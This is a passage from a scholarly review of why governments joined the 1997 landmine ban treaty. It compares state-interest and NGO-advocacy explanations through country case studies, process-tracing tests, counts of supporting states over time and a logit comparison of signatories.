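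Promises also required little of governments. The ICRC complained in 1996 of two central European presidents who sought foreign help with their mines while their own armies were laying more. A signature from a government at war is better evidence that it wanted to be seen supporting a ban than that it had given up mines.

The early renunciations are harder for a realist to explain, because a state that gives up a useful weapon on its own gets nothing in return from its neighbours. A realist can answer that mines were useless, so the state needed nothing in return. But then it also had no military reason to announce the decision, since an army that has lost interest in a weapon usually just stops buying it. The small military loss explains why a government could renounce mines, but not why it chose to, or why so many did so within about three years.

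The timing raises another problem for this argument. In January 1994 the ICRC's military experts still considered the mine indispensable, and at the treaty talks in 1995 most states refused to give it up, usually at the insistence of their defence ministries. Rutherford describes the ban treaty as the first ban on a weapon in widespread use. The Cold War had ended years earlier, and nothing on the battlefield made mines much less useful between 1995 and 1997. The ministries may have been exaggerating their need for mines, since keeping the option open had little downside for them. If so, someone had to challenge their claims for the ban to happen.

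Groves and Bromund report evidence against their own argument. In a survey taken after the signing, delegates to the first Ottawa meeting named NGO pressure as the main reason states had supported the ban. The delegates may have told a flattering story. But if governments had already decided to give up mines, as Groves and Bromund also maintain, it's hard to see why pressure would have been needed.

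### Measuring cost without looking at who joined

The sceptics' argument easily becomes circular. Sceptics can treat France's decision to join the ban as evidence that it didn't need mines, and India's decision to stay out as evidence that it did. If a state's decision is the only evidence of how much it needed mines, the theory would fit any list of members, so it can't explain why some states joined and others didn't.

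To avoid this, researchers have to measure the cost from evidence that predates the decision. There are several options, and none is clean.

| Evidence from before the decision | What suggests a high cost | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Recent use | The army laid mines in its latest wars | A weapon kept for a war that hasn't come looks useless |
| Stocks and production | Large modern stocks, or a domestic industry | Old stocks can outlast the plans behind them |
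| Threat | A land border with a stronger, hostile neighbour | Other obstacles might do the same job |
| Substitutes | No money for sensors or more artillery | Armies tend to want both |
| War plans and simulations | Defences fail without mines | Results depend on the attack that planners assume |

These measures can give different results for the same country. The United States had 19 million mines of all types in stock at the time of the Gulf War, which suggests that a ban would have a high military cost. But it used very few of them there, which suggests that the cost would be low. A researcher who picks the measure after seeing which states joined the treaty is again reasoning in a circle. Statistical studies can reduce this problem by applying the same measure of threat to every state.

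An independent measure of a state's need for mines does not always predict whether it will join the ban, as Finland and India show. In 2010 the sceptics Groves and Bromund named South Korea, Israel, Georgia and Finland as states that needed mines against dangerous neighbours. Finland still joined the treaty in 2012, though it is one of the five members that have since used the withdrawal clause. India is the opposite case. An Indian general told the ICRC that his country had chosen not to lay antipersonnel mines along the Pakistani border in peacetime, even against infiltrators, and that well-trained troops lost only an estimated 1–3% of their men when breaching minefields in the wars with Pakistan. He endorsed the call for a ban, but his government refused to sign.

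The regional pattern in Rutherford's figures still supports the state-interest account as a tendency, and neither case refutes it. But the two cases together suggest that military need alone didn't settle the decision, even for states with a hostile neighbour.

### Did campaigners change the perceived cost?

Governments act on how useful they believe a weapon is, and few had checked whether their beliefs about mines were right. Petrova (2010), in *Banning Obsolete Weapons or Reshaping Perceptions of Military Utility*, argues that the dispute over whether mines worked was part of the struggle to ban them. Before the campaign, armies used mines routinely and nobody asked them for reasons. Campaigners publicized the harm to civilians and questioned the military benefit, until users had to prove that they needed mines and could use them safely.

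If she is right, the sceptics have part of the causal order backwards. The low military cost made the ban easier, but it was also partly a conclusion that campaigners had to persuade governments to accept, as the ICRC's study tried to do. The state-interest and advocacy accounts would then be complementary.

This argument can become circular too, if a state's decision to join or refuse is the only evidence of whether it changed its mind. Different people attended the two unanimous ICRC meetings, so the change in position between 1994 and 1996 doesn't establish that anyone changed their mind. Better evidence would be a defence ministry that argued for mines, looked at the case against them and then dropped its objection to a ban before its government decided.

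Campaigners could convince an army that landmines had little military value where that was true. They had much less chance with a general who expected a massed attack on foot, because the Livermore result may well have been right for that situation. The fifteen retired officers didn't change the American decision in 1997.

Mines can also come to seem more useful again after states have given them up. The foreword to *The Ottawa Treaty and Convention on Cluster Munitions*, a paper from the British think tank Policy Exchange, cites drones and sensors among the changes in warfare since 1997 that call for a rethink. Writing about the paper in the *Spectator*, Yuan Yi Zhu calls mines a cheap and effective way to limit an enemy's movement. *Withdrawal symptoms*, a 2026 essay, contains the reply that a worse security environment doesn't make a useless weapon useful. The ICRC proposed drones and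 sensors as substitutes for mines in 1996, so the same technology has now been used to argue both for banning mines and for reconsidering the ban.

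## Case studies of how governments were won over

Most governments could do without mines, but that doesn't explain why any particular government gave them up. To learn that, researchers have to reconstruct who raised the matter, who objected, and what happened before the objectors gave way, a method political scientists call process tracing.

### Following a decision step by step

Researchers who use process tracing look for diagnostic evidence, meaning evidence that helps to tell one explanation from another. Collier (2011) explains in *Understanding Process Tracing* that the method also depends on careful description. For Canada, that means finding out what the foreign minister and the defence minister each wanted at several dates, because explaining a change requires knowing where it started. Mahoney divides the task into showing that one event took place, that another followed it, and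 that the first caused the second. Showing causation is usually the hard part.

Collier describes four tests, which differ in what a researcher can conclude from finding or not finding the evidence. The examples below concern the claim that campaigners persuaded a defence ministry to drop its objection to a ban.

| Test | Example of evidence | If the researcher finds it | If it is missing |
|---|---|---|---|
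| Straw in the wind | Campaigners met the minister that year | The claim is slightly stronger | The claim is slightly weaker |
| Hoop | The ministry had heard the campaigners' case before it changed its mind | The claim survives | The claim is false |
| Smoking gun | A private memo gives the campaign as the reason | The claim is confirmed | The claim is somewhat weaker |
| Doubly decisive | Full minutes of the deciding meeting show the campaigners' case winning | The claim is confirmed and its rivals fail | The claim is false |

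Real evidence is rarely this clean. In a 2019 addendum, Collier recommends newer work that treats the tests as matters of degree and uses Bayes' rule:

odds after the evidence = odds before × (chance of the evidence if the claim is true ÷ chance of it if the claim is false).

Suppose, using invented numbers, that there is a 50% chance that campaigners changed a minister's mind. If they did, the chance that the minister thanks them in public is 90%. If the minister had other reasons, it is 60%. Public thanks therefore raise the probability that the campaigners were responsible only from 50% to 60%. A frank private memo crediting them is much rarer, but it is stronger evidence. If the chances of finding one are 20% and 2%, finding it raises the probability from 50% to about 91%, while not finding it lowers the probability only to about 45%. Most of the published evidence on landmines is more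 like the public thanks than the private memo.

The method has other limits. Two explanations can both be true of the same decision. For example, a ministry may have little use for mines and also want campaigners to stop sending it letters. Even a complete account of how Ottawa reached a decision doesn't show how many other governments decided the same way. Scholars also tend to trace the campaigns that worked. In *Transnational Civil Society and Advocacy in World Politics*, a review of seven books on international campaigning, Price (2003) grants some merit to the complaint that this research neglects failures.

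### Price's four techniques

In his 1998 article on the successful campaign to ban landmines, Price identifies four techniques campaigners used to change what governments considered morally acceptable.

The campaigners' simplest method was to spread information. Governments knew little about what mines did after a war, but aid groups saw the effects because they fitted the artificial legs. A 1991 study found more than 30,000 amputees among Cambodia's 8.5 million people, and another 5,000 in the refugee camps on the Thai border. Figures like these reached newspapers and parliaments, but so did far less accurate ones. Rutherford quotes a Red Cross deminer who worked out that the number of mines claimed for Angola would have required four jumbo jets full of mines every day for twenty years. Hardly anyone checked such claims until the last months before the signing. The false numbers seem to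 have worked as well as the true ones, which is a problem for the view that campaigners won governments over by educating them.

Campaigners also built networks that included people inside governments. In the United States their main ally was Patrick Leahy, a senator from Vermont who had met children disabled by mines in Central America. He worked closely with Bobby Muller of the Vietnam Veterans of America Foundation. The Senate passed Leahy's amendment to stop American exports of mines in 1992 and extended it the next year by 100 votes to none. In January 1993 Leahy also helped the French aid group Handicap International lobby the French government, by writing the group a letter encouraging France to call for a review of the CCW's mine rules.

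Price calls the next technique grafting, which means attaching a new norm to one that people already accept. Campaigners linked mines to weapons that were already taboo by saying that mines had killed and maimed more people than nuclear, biological and chemical weapons combined. They also appealed to the laws of war, under which an attack is illegal if it harms civilians out of proportion to its military purpose. A commander who lays a mine can't make that judgement, because the harm may come years later. These arguments did not persuade everyone. Robert Sherman, an American arms control official, objected that no shell or bomb can tell a child from a soldier either, though he conceded that mines differ in how long they last.

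Other campaigns provide some evidence that grafting helps. Price reports in a later review that a norm against extrajudicial killings spread quickly because nobody had to reopen the debate on the human rights standards it rested on. But a determined campaigner can nearly always find an older rule to build on. To show that grafting matters, researchers would therefore need to find that failed campaigns had no suitable rule to graft onto or grafted poorly.

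Finally, campaigners made governments justify the weapon in public. This was awkward for the hold-outs, who had to defend the mine while expressing sympathy for its victims. In September 1997 the US defense secretary, William Cohen, complained in the *Washington Post* that press coverage made his country look largely responsible for the tragedy. Some US packages mixed antipersonnel with antitank mines, and the Clinton administration proposed calling the antipersonnel ones submunitions or anti-handling devices. The relabelling suggests that the administration felt some pressure, but it also shows that a government can respond to a demand for justification by renaming its weapons instead of giving them up.

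### Rutherford on agenda-setting

Rutherford discusses much of the same material, using research on how the media influence public debate. He distinguishes two levels of agenda-setting. At the first, campaigners got governments and the public to think about landmines at all, mainly through startling statistics and victims' stories. At the second, they changed how people thought about mines by presenting them as illegal and by turning the negotiations into a contest over who would lead.

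Rutherford's best evidence concerns the first level. Soviet forces used more mines in Afghanistan in the 1980s than all professional armies did in the 1990s, and Cambodia was filling with mines in the same years. Yet no government proposed a ban, so the suffering alone was evidently not enough to prompt one. People had laid most of the mines by hand, so Rutherford also rejects the explanation that mines drew attention because new technology let aircraft and artillery scatter thousands of them in minutes.

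The end of the Cold War is harder to dismiss as an explanation. It came after years in which mines were neglected and before they got attention, and it let aid workers into countries they could not previously reach. Rutherford replies that the end of the Cold War can't explain why governments took up mines rather than, say, child soldiers. That is fair, but it makes the campaign only a necessary part of the explanation. Luck may have helped too. Mark Gwozdecky, a Canadian diplomat, said in 1997 that negotiators had nothing else on the arms control agenda to distract them.

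Price's first technique belongs to Rutherford's first level, and grafting and public justification belong to the second. The main difference is that Price claims more than Rutherford. He thinks campaigners changed what states regarded as legitimate, and that this helps explain the ban. Showing how getting landmines onto the agenda led governments to sign requires evidence about particular governments.

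### How the ICBL worked

The ICBL was a loose coalition in which national groups lobbied their own governments. Rutherford (1999), in *The Landmine Ban and NGOs*, found that the campaign relied on telephones, fax machines and personal visits, although people at the time often credited the internet. E-mail became common among members only around 1996, and they used it mostly to coordinate with each other. Muller rejected the idea that e-mail had moved governments and attributed the result to money and ordinary political strength. In 1997 American campaigners drove 7,500 miles in five weeks and gave more than a thousand talks.

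The strength of these national groups varied widely. In Norway, the government worked alongside NGOs and churches (Bolton 2008, *Governance & Post-Statist Security*). Elsewhere there was hardly any campaign, particularly where the army had a strong hold on the government. *The Ottawa Process* (Collins 1998) describes a Canadian government survey of people at the signing events. Officials who replied tended to give national NGOs less credit than international NGOs and the international media. Most of these officials came from Africa and other places where national coalitions were often weak. The survey suggests that many governments signed without much pressure from home, but it is poor evidence because only 201 of about 2,400 people filled it in.

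At the CCW talks, the ICBL circulated a list of "good guys", the states that supported a ban. The press reported it, and governments that weren't on it had to explain why. The list cost almost nothing to produce, and it worked even on countries where the campaign had few members. It also gave governments something to gain by moving early, which fits Petrova's argument about praise.

Some campaigners got seats on official delegations. Canada took representatives of Mines Action Canada, the national coalition, to the CCW negotiations in 1995 and 1996. The campaigners risked becoming too friendly with their hosts to criticize them, but they learned what governments were saying to each other in private.

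Campaigners demanded a total ban throughout, with no exceptions for any country or type of mine. Leahy argued that a treaty that works by stigma can't hold different nations to different standards. The demand was easy to understand, and any exception a government asked for stood out. It also kept the talks away from military detail. Canadian diplomats also avoided debating the military value of mines, because they feared it would send the negotiations back to the forums that required consensus. Krause (2014), in *Transnational civil society activism and international security politics*, likewise counts vague goals among the obstacles to campaigns on security.

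The ICBL held conferences in Asia, Africa, Europe and Latin America, which gave governments a date by which to have something to announce.

### Canada

Canada is the best-documented case, and some of the pressure for restrictions there came from inside the government. The political scientist Brian Tomlin traced Canada's policy in the *Canadian Foreign Policy Journal*'s issue *The Global Movement to Ban Landmines* (1998) and in related work, which Collins summarizes. Before 1995, meetings between NGOs and officials mostly frustrated both sides. The foreign minister, André Ouellet, thought it futile to pay for clearing mines while others were laying new ones. He wanted to destroy Canada's stockpile and back an American motion at the UN to halt exports. The defence minister, David Collenette, blocked both ideas and eventually accepted only a Canadian moratorium on exports.

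Ouellet then went further and said that, in his personal view, mines should be banned everywhere. Robert Lawson, a desk officer in the foreign ministry, faxed the transcript to Mines Action Canada. The campaigners flooded the minister's office with congratulations on Canada's new policy, though no such policy existed yet.

An official had set off the flood of letters, so it was only partly evidence of public pressure on the government. The foreign ministry was split. Its human security division worked with the campaigners, while its arms control division had the support of the defence department. So one part of the government used the campaign against another. Tomlin also gives the NGOs a large role. By his account, ministers needed to know that the public was behind them, and Ouellet could see from polls and heavy mail that it was. But at least as much credit belongs to a minister who was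 already troubled and a junior official who sent faxes.

The decision to call a treaty conference was even more personal. In the autumn of 1996, officials warned Lloyd Axworthy, Ouellet's successor, that negotiations on a ban were deadlocked, according to *A Minister from Manitoba*, Laflamme's (2025) review of Axworthy's memoir. Seventy-four states came to Ottawa that October, and fifty of them, including the United States, Britain and France, signed a declaration calling for a ban at the earliest opportunity. The declaration set no deadline, but Axworthy announced one anyway, and the campaigners stood and applauded. Many diplomats, including some who supported a ban, thought the move rash. American officials resented the surprise, according to the Wilson Center, a Washington research institute.

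The partnership came under strain the next summer over an American request to exempt Korea. Axworthy spoke of possibly "providing some exceptionality", and an official told Mines Action Canada that he could perhaps understand exceptions for difficult places. Celina Tuttle, the coalition's coordinator, replied, "If you're thinking about blinking, you're going to blink!", and the coalition alerted its members. In the last hours of the Oslo talks, Canada supported giving the United States more time. Valerie Warmington, who chaired Mines Action Canada and was on the Canadian delegation, told her colleagues at home, and they put out a press release attacking the Canadian government.

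The final text had no exception for Korea. The pressure may have helped keep it out, but most of the states in Oslo opposed the American amendments anyway, so Canada might not have been able to deliver an exception even if it had wanted to. Still, the episode is evidence against the suspicion that the government had tamed the NGOs. Beier and Crosby (1998) raised a broader suspicion, asking whether the process had merely given older military and economic interests a new outlet. Collins replies that the campaigners knew their partners' limits and wanted a ban, not to transform the state.

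Other studies of Canada emphasize different causes. Hynek's *Humanitarian Arms Control* traces the partnership to a change in how the Canadian government worked. Lemieux (2018), in *The Cascade of Global Norms*, interviewed Canadian officials and campaigners and found that trust mattered most, along with "connectors" who could link the two groups. But she interviewed only members of the winning coalition, and people in the defence department might have remembered less trust and more pressure.

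### South Africa and Mozambique

South Africa had been Africa's largest mine producer and had used mines heavily in neighbouring countries. In February 1997, just before an ICBL conference in Maputo, Mozambique, it announced an immediate ban on using, producing and exporting mines. Mozambique, which was badly mined, announced its own ban during the conference.

Rutherford credits the government's decision to ban landmines to a South African coalition of more than a hundred groups that had been campaigning since 1993. Its members had unusual access because many had fought apartheid alongside people who were now ministers, but that access came from the 1994 election. The previous government had also used landmines in wars that the new one did not want to continue, so giving them up required little sacrifice and marked a break with the past.

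Rutherford has one nearly conclusive piece of evidence. South Africa's defence minister, Joe Modise, told him in an interview in May 1997 that General Schwarzkopf's support for a ban had greatly influenced the decision. Schwarzkopf had signed the retired officers' letter to President Clinton the year before. Muller's foundation had paid for the letter in the hope of changing American policy, but it seems to have influenced South African policy more. Modise was speaking after the event to a sympathetic researcher, but a politician who wanted to flatter himself or the local campaign would probably not have credited a foreign general.

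Many other African states declared support for the Ottawa process soon afterwards. Rutherford thinks they were following South Africa, which would fit a norm cascade. But the ICBL had also brought its campaigners to the region for a conference that week, so advocacy could explain the declarations equally well. To tell the two explanations apart, a researcher would need to find governments that heard the South African announcement but had no contact with the conference.

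### Britain and France

In January 1997 Diana, Princess of Wales, visited minefields in Angola as a guest of the British Red Cross and the HALO Trust, a mine-clearance charity. She called for a ban, which was not British policy, and a government figure called her a "loose cannon". Labour won the election in May and announced a ban within weeks, but kept a right to use mines in exceptional circumstances. It later dropped that exception.

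Rutherford argues that Diana and the NGOs behind her trips changed British opinion and then held Labour to its pledge to ban landmines. The first claim needs a check on timing that he doesn't make. The pledge was already in Labour's election platform, and if the party decided on it before January 1997, Diana can't have caused it, but Rutherford doesn't say when the party decided. Britain's position also changed less abruptly than he suggests. He places it among the treaty's strongest opponents until mid-1997, but it had signed the Ottawa declaration in October 1996, and *Influence and Outcome* (Chester 1999), a master's thesis by a US Army officer, lists it among the allies that renounced mines in early 1996.

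The evidence for the second half is better. Between May and December the same government, with the same army, gave up an exception it had just insisted on keeping, and an election can't explain that. Campaigners objected to the exception, and the treaty then taking shape would not allow it. Either alone would have made the exception hard to defend.

France also changed its position after an election. The Socialists and their allies won a parliamentary majority in June 1997, and the new government soon backed the Ottawa process. Handicap International had already been lobbying French politicians for years. In both countries, campaigners were experienced and the army had fairly little need for mines before the election, so the change of government looks like the immediate cause.

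New governments had also taken office before the decisions in Canada and South Africa. This is weak evidence that a change of government matters, because most democracies hold an election every few years and some new government will have preceded almost any decision. Still, ministers plausibly find it easier to abandon a position they never defended. After years of work, a campaign's success can therefore depend on an election that voters decided mostly on other issues.

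### Japan and Australia

Japan and Australia committed themselves only in the last weeks before the signing. Both were close American allies and had preferred to negotiate in the consensus forums. Keizo Obuchi, who became foreign minister in September 1997, led the push in Japan. Like Ouellet in Canada before him, he thought it inconsistent to pay for mine clearance abroad while refusing to ban the weapon.

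These two decisions fit the norm cascade better than the earlier ones do. The mine's military value hadn't changed since the summer, but Britain and France were no longer among the hold-outs, and Washington had failed to amend the treaty in Oslo. The cause also got a lot of publicity that autumn. Diana died the day before the Oslo conference opened, Norway's prime minister proposed naming the treaty after her, and the ICBL won the Nobel Peace Prize in October. No one can say how much of the late movement came from other countries' signatures and how much from the publicity.

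Popular demand explains Japan's decision least of all. In a 1996 Gallup International poll of 21 countries that Rutherford cites, 58% of Japanese wanted their country to sign a ban, the lowest share in any country polled. More than 80% did in Russia and India, but neither government signed. Public support may help a foreign minister who wants a ban, but it didn't force the Russian or Indian government to accept one.

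### The United States

American campaigners had more advantages than almost any others. At the UN in 1994, President Clinton became the first leader to call for an eventual ban. In late 1995 American troops went to Bosnia, where their commanders worried openly about mines. In March 1996 Madeleine Albright, then ambassador to the UN, returned from Angola and wrote Clinton a confidential letter asking him to rethink American policy on mines, which leaked. Within a few months, editorial writers, the Pope, the UN secretary-general and retired generals had all called for a ban.

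The policy that Clinton announced on 16 May 1996 changed little. The United States would seek a global ban later, and until then it would keep its self-destructing mines and its mines in Korea.

Chester gives two explanations for why such a strong campaign failed. The first is the election that November. Clinton was vulnerable over his own lack of military service and was facing Bob Dole, a badly wounded veteran of the Second World War, so he couldn't risk looking careless with soldiers' lives. The people who wanted a ban were mostly his own voters and had no other candidate to turn to. The second is that officials eventually put forward a remarkably united position, although Albright's letter shows that they didn't all agree at first, and outsiders could not match their influence.

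If the election had been the main obstacle, Clinton should have become more flexible after winning it, since he could never run again. But in September 1997 his negotiators went to Oslo with five linked demands, which Rutherford describes as a take-it-or-leave-it package. The demands included a right to withdraw in a national emergency and a new definition that would have protected the mixed mine packages. When the other states refused them, Clinton refused to join the treaty. The military's objections had continued after the election, which suggests that they were the bigger obstacle.

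The American campaign did win measures that the Pentagon could accept. The export ban stayed in force, and in early 1996 Clinton signed Leahy's one-year moratorium on using the mines, which was not due to start until 1999. Campaigners in Washington used all the techniques that Price describes, and they had more money and better-known allies than those in Pretoria. They lost where the armed forces had a specific war plan to defend and a president who would not overrule them.

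### Other places where campaigning failed

Öztürk's master's thesis, *The Case of the Mine Ban Treaty* (2012), compared the United States and Cuba, which have never joined the treaty, with Turkey, which stayed out in 1997 but joined later. She tested two explanations. The first was the domestic impact of the norm against landmines, meaning how much the issue mattered in national politics and whether foreign campaigns could find local partners. The second was the level of crisis, or roughly how threatened the state was. She found that the level of crisis directly hindered or enabled the International Campaign to Ban Landmines (ICBL), while domestic impact had no direct effect.

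Three countries are too few to settle the matter, and governments partly choose whether to see themselves as in crisis. Knowing that Turkey eventually joined may also incline a researcher to see its crisis as easing. But the result matches what happened in Washington, and it suggests how the explanations fit together. Campaigners could decide whether, or at least when, a government joined if it felt safe, but even a good campaign got little more than expressions of concern from a government that felt threatened.

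Price draws a similar view from Susan Burgerman's research on human rights campaigns. One condition for success is that leaders both control their armed forces and care about their country's reputation abroad. Canada, Britain and South Africa had such leaders in 1997. Clinton also cared about his country's reputation, but he deferred to his generals on what they needed in Korea.

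## Counts and statistics on when and which states joined

Histories of Canada, South Africa or the United States don't show how the other 190 or so governments decided. To try to fill that gap, some researchers have counted how many states supported a ban at each date, and others have used statistics to compare the states that joined with those that stayed out.

### How fast support grew

The most detailed series of counts is in an appendix to Petrova's 2019 article on naming and praising. Her early figures come from lists that the ICBL kept at the time. The last column of the table shows the share of states still outside at the start of each interval that joined during it, averaged per month. These shares are based on a total of 193 states, which is roughly what her percentages imply.

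| Date | States in favour | What they had done | New states per month | Share of remaining states joining per month |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| August 1994 | 4 | Made a statement or adopted a policy for a full ban | – | – |
| March 1996 | 26 | Same | 1.2 | 0.6% |
| April 1996 | 34 | Same | 8.0 | 4.8% |
| October 1996 | 50 | Took part in the first Ottawa conference | 2.7 | 1.7% |
| June 1997 | 97 | Endorsed the Brussels Declaration | 5.9 | 4.1% |
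| December 1997 | 122 | Signed the treaty | 4.2 | 4.3% |
| December 1998 | 130 | Signed the treaty | 0.7 | 0.9% |

Support grew slowly at first. The ICBL listed 11 states as supporting a ban in January 1995 and 21 in October, and it added little more than one a month until March 1996. Eight more states declared their support in April 1996. Growth slowed again over the summer, but the total nearly doubled between October 1996 and June 1997.

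The counts in the third column are hard to compare because the meaning of "in favour" changes three times. Up to April 1996, it meant that a government had called for a comprehensive ban. The 50 states of October 1996 went to Ottawa as full participants. Their invitation committed them to work for a treaty at the earliest possible date, but only to "progressive reductions" in laying new mines until then. The United States was one of the 50 but never signed the treaty. Only the last two rows count signatures.

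Other measures give different totals for the same months. Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *Mine Ban Treaty* (2014) puts the number of countries with some kind of unilateral ban at about 40 in May 1996, a few weeks after the ICBL counted 34 supporters. In December 1996, 155 states voted for the UN resolution. By that measure, 80% of states backed a ban two months after the first Ottawa conference.

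Most of the jumps also coincide with conferences. Six of the 21 states on the October 1995 list had joined since July, around the time the CCW conference opened in Vienna. The jump of April 1996 came as the talks resumed in Geneva. Conferences probably brought decisions forward, but campaigners also did their counting at them, so a government that decided in February 1997 doesn't appear in the series until June.

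### Testing the one-third hypothesis

Finnemore and Sikkink put the tipping point for landmines in May 1997, when they count 60 supporters, about a third of all states. Adding their figure to Petrova's series shows that ten states joined in the seven months before May 1997, 37 between then and the end of June, and 25 in the rest of the year. So the pace rose from 1.4 states a month to 37 just as support reached a third of states.

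But the rate then dropped back to about four states a month. If each new member adds to the pressure on the rest, a cascade shouldn't slow down within weeks while half of all states are still outside. The two sources probably counted different things. Finnemore and Sikkink don't say what a government had to do to count as a supporter, whereas the 97 states in Brussels only had to endorse a declaration. Without the May figure, Petrova's series passes a third of states (64) at an unknown point between October 1996 and June 1997. It has no counts between those dates, so we can't use it to check whether joining sped up at that point.

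Petrova's own date, April 1996, fits the counts better. Support grew by 1.2 states a month before then and by an average of 4.4 a month from then until the signing. However, the case for that month depends on only five governments. On 22 April, the day the Geneva conference opened, 29 states (15%) wanted an immediate ban, and by the time Canada formally announced its own meeting, 34 did. Governments were making speeches about mines at the conference anyway. In the six months that followed, only 1.7% of the remaining states joined each month, well below the rate in 1997.

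The result changes again if adopting the norm means becoming legally bound by it. *Security and Human Rights in Conflict* (Bae 2003), a master's thesis at the University of Georgia, counts 65 ratifications before 1 March 1999, or 34% of states. By this measure, support reached a third of states more than a year after the supposed cascade, when few new states were signing.

The counts are therefore somewhat better evidence for an early take-off than for a tipping point in May 1997. They don't establish an exact threshold, because they show only that support began to grow faster at some level between 15% and 50%.

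### Imitation or a common cause

Total support for the ban, graphed over time, forms a rough S, with a slow start, a steep middle and a flat end. States that ignore each other completely can produce practically the same curve, although scholars often read an S shape as a sign that states were copying each other.

Suppose first that imitation is all that matters. If p is the share of states that have joined, then each month a share b × p of the remaining states joins them. Support then follows a logistic curve:

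p(t) = 1 / (1 + e^(−b(t − m))),

where m is the month in which half the states have joined.

Now suppose instead that no government pays any attention to the others. The military value of mines falls steadily everywhere, and each government joins when the value drops below a limit of its own. If these limits follow a bell curve, the dates of joining do too, with a standard deviation of σ months around the same midpoint m. The share that has joined by month t is then

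p(t) = Φ((t − m)/σ),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. When b equals 1.7/σ, the two curves are never more than about one percentage point apart. For 193 states and a σ of six months, they give these totals:

| Months from the midpoint | States joined if all imitate | States joined if none imitate |
|---|---|---|
| 12 before | 6 | 4 |
| 6 before | 30 | 31 |
| 6 after | 163 | 162 |
| 12 after | 187 | 189 |

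Someone would have to count supporters to within two states to tell these apart. For May 1996 the real sources differ by six.

A shared shock can make states sign a treaty even faster. In 1999 the UN adopted a treaty against the financing of terrorism. Elsig and Milewicz report in *The Politics of Treaty Signature* that its signatories rose from 42 to 131 in the three months after the attacks of 11 September 2001. That is about 30 states a month, five times the pace of the landmine ban in its busiest long interval. The treaty had already been open for signature for nearly two years, but now every government had seen the same attack. The attacks weren't the only influence, because diplomats in New York were also urging their capitals to sign. The landmine ban also had shared events in 1997, including Diana's death, the Nobel Prize and a signing date that Axworthy had announced a year ahead.

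The last column of the first table allows a slightly better test. If pressure grows with membership, the share of remaining states that joins each month should grow too. Membership rose from 26% in October 1996 to 50% in June 1997, but the monthly share barely rose, from 4.1% in the months after the first date to 4.3% in the months after the second.

That seems to count against imitation, but it isn't conclusive, because the most willing states join first and leave the reluctant ones behind. If 50 of the 193 states would not have joined in those years under any pressure, and we leave them out, the share of the others joining each month rises from 6.3% to 9.1%, as the cascade explanation predicts. Whether the figures support imitation therefore depends on how many such states there were, which we can't determine from the counts.

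### The states left after December 1997

Signing nearly stopped after the ceremony in Ottawa. Of the roughly 70 states that had not signed, only eight did so in the next twelve months and, by UNODA's total, three more before the treaty closed for signature in March 1999. Peer pressure should have been at its strongest right after the ceremony, when 63% of states had signed and the Nobel Prize had just been awarded.

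Some of that drop is an effect of the ceremony, which gave governments that would otherwise have signed in the spring of 1998 a good reason to sign in December 1997 instead. But the drop also suggests that states were spread unevenly between eager and reluctant, with many having low thresholds and joining quickly, and a smaller group having thresholds so high that the example of 122 others made little difference.

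Not all of that second group were refusing to join. Human Rights Watch's *MBT Signature and Ratification*, part of a 1999 survey, covers 48 African countries. Thirty-five signed in Ottawa, and five more had joined by March 1999, including Chad and Sierra Leone. The remaining eight were the Central African Republic, Comoros, both Congos, Eritrea, Liberia, Nigeria and Somalia. Several were at war or had only just stopped fighting, and Somalia had no working central government able to sign. We can learn little from such states about whether peer pressure works. India and the United States are more informative because they had functioning governments that considered the treaty and turned it down.

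States kept joining after the curve flattened. The treaty had 161 parties by the end of 2014, according to the Center for Nonproliferation Studies, so about 29 states that never signed had joined by other means, at a rate of less than two a year. Older treaties have taken even longer to gain members. Wallace, in *Regulating Conflict*, found that some states took more than four decades to ratify the Geneva Conventions of 1949, though every state has now done so. The governments that joined the landmine treaty one at a time over fifteen years don't look much like they were rushing to follow others. Their own circumstances, such as the end of a war or a change of regime, probably mattered more than how many states had already joined.

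### What a signature was worth

All of this assumes that a signature reflects commitment, but a government can sign a treaty for the praise and never ratify it. *Signed but Not Sealed* (Andersson Sundén, Sánchez García and colleagues, 2026) examines the gap between signing and ratifying in a database of 128 arms control agreements. It reports that 25% of signatories to the Arms Trade Treaty and 28% of signatories to the treaty banning nuclear weapons had not ratified.

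They tested whether the gap was larger for treaties with more intrusive inspections, procedures for settling disputes, or many members instead of two. None of these made a significant difference. They suspect domestic politics is the cause, but they base this on case studies and earlier research because the database doesn't measure it.

Although signing the landmine treaty required little of governments, nearly all that signed went on to accept the legal obligation by ratifying it. In 2014 only one signatory had still not ratified. Some took a while. Of the 40 African countries that had signed or acceded by the end of March 1999, only 17 were bound by the treaty.

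Signing and ratifying can have different causes. Elsig and Milewicz studied 52 worldwide treaties from 1990 to 2005 and found that states that took a larger part in negotiating a treaty were more likely to sign it, but not reliably more likely to ratify it promptly. Their explanation is that diplomats who have spent months on a text become attached to it, particularly to the parts they wrote, and don't want to let down colleagues who made concessions, so they go home and argue for signing. They have much less say at the ratification stage, when parliaments and interest groups take over. Another possible explanation is that governments send large delegations to negotiations whose result they already mean to sign.

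If the diplomats do matter, some of the pressure to sign the landmine treaty built up among a few hundred people at the conferences in Vienna, Brussels and Oslo. That would be a different kind of peer influence from a government seeing the number of states joining rise and deciding it has to follow. Pressure among diplomats can't explain every signature, because at least 33 of the 122 signatories were not among the 89 states that adopted the text in Oslo.

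### Who signed: Bae's comparison of 193 states

Bae's thesis examines how states that had signed by 1 March 1999 differed from those that had not. It uses a logit model, which estimates how much each characteristic of a state raises or lowers the odds that the state signed. (Odds of 3 to 1 mean a 75% chance.) The main estimates are below, with standard errors in brackets and asterisks marking those that were statistically significant by Bae's test.

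| Characteristic | How Bae measured it | Estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Need for self-defence | Military spending as a percentage of GDP | −0.281 (0.128)* |
| Hostile borders | Kilometres of border with past enemies, rivals or ideological opponents | −0.0013 (0.0005)* |
| Powerful ally | Defence pact or similar agreement with a major power | 2.936 (1.043)* |
| Troops abroad | Number of soldiers | −0.00019 (0.00012) |
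| Unstable regime | Few years since the last change of regime | 0.037 (0.026) |
| Human rights | Freedom House score for civil liberties, from 1 to 7 | 0.211 (0.173) |
| Wealth | GDP per head, in dollars | 0.00009 (0.00014) |
| Trade | Trade as a percentage of GDP | −0.003 (0.004) |
| Arms exports | Millions of dollars | 0.001 (0.001) |

Bae also expected threats to matter less to rich countries. A mine can cost as little as three dollars, and a rich army can afford alternatives. The model therefore lets the effects of defence needs, borders, troops abroad and regime stability vary with GDP per head. The table's estimates for those four factors apply to a hypothetical country with zero GDP per head. The effects of defence needs and borders weaken as income rises.

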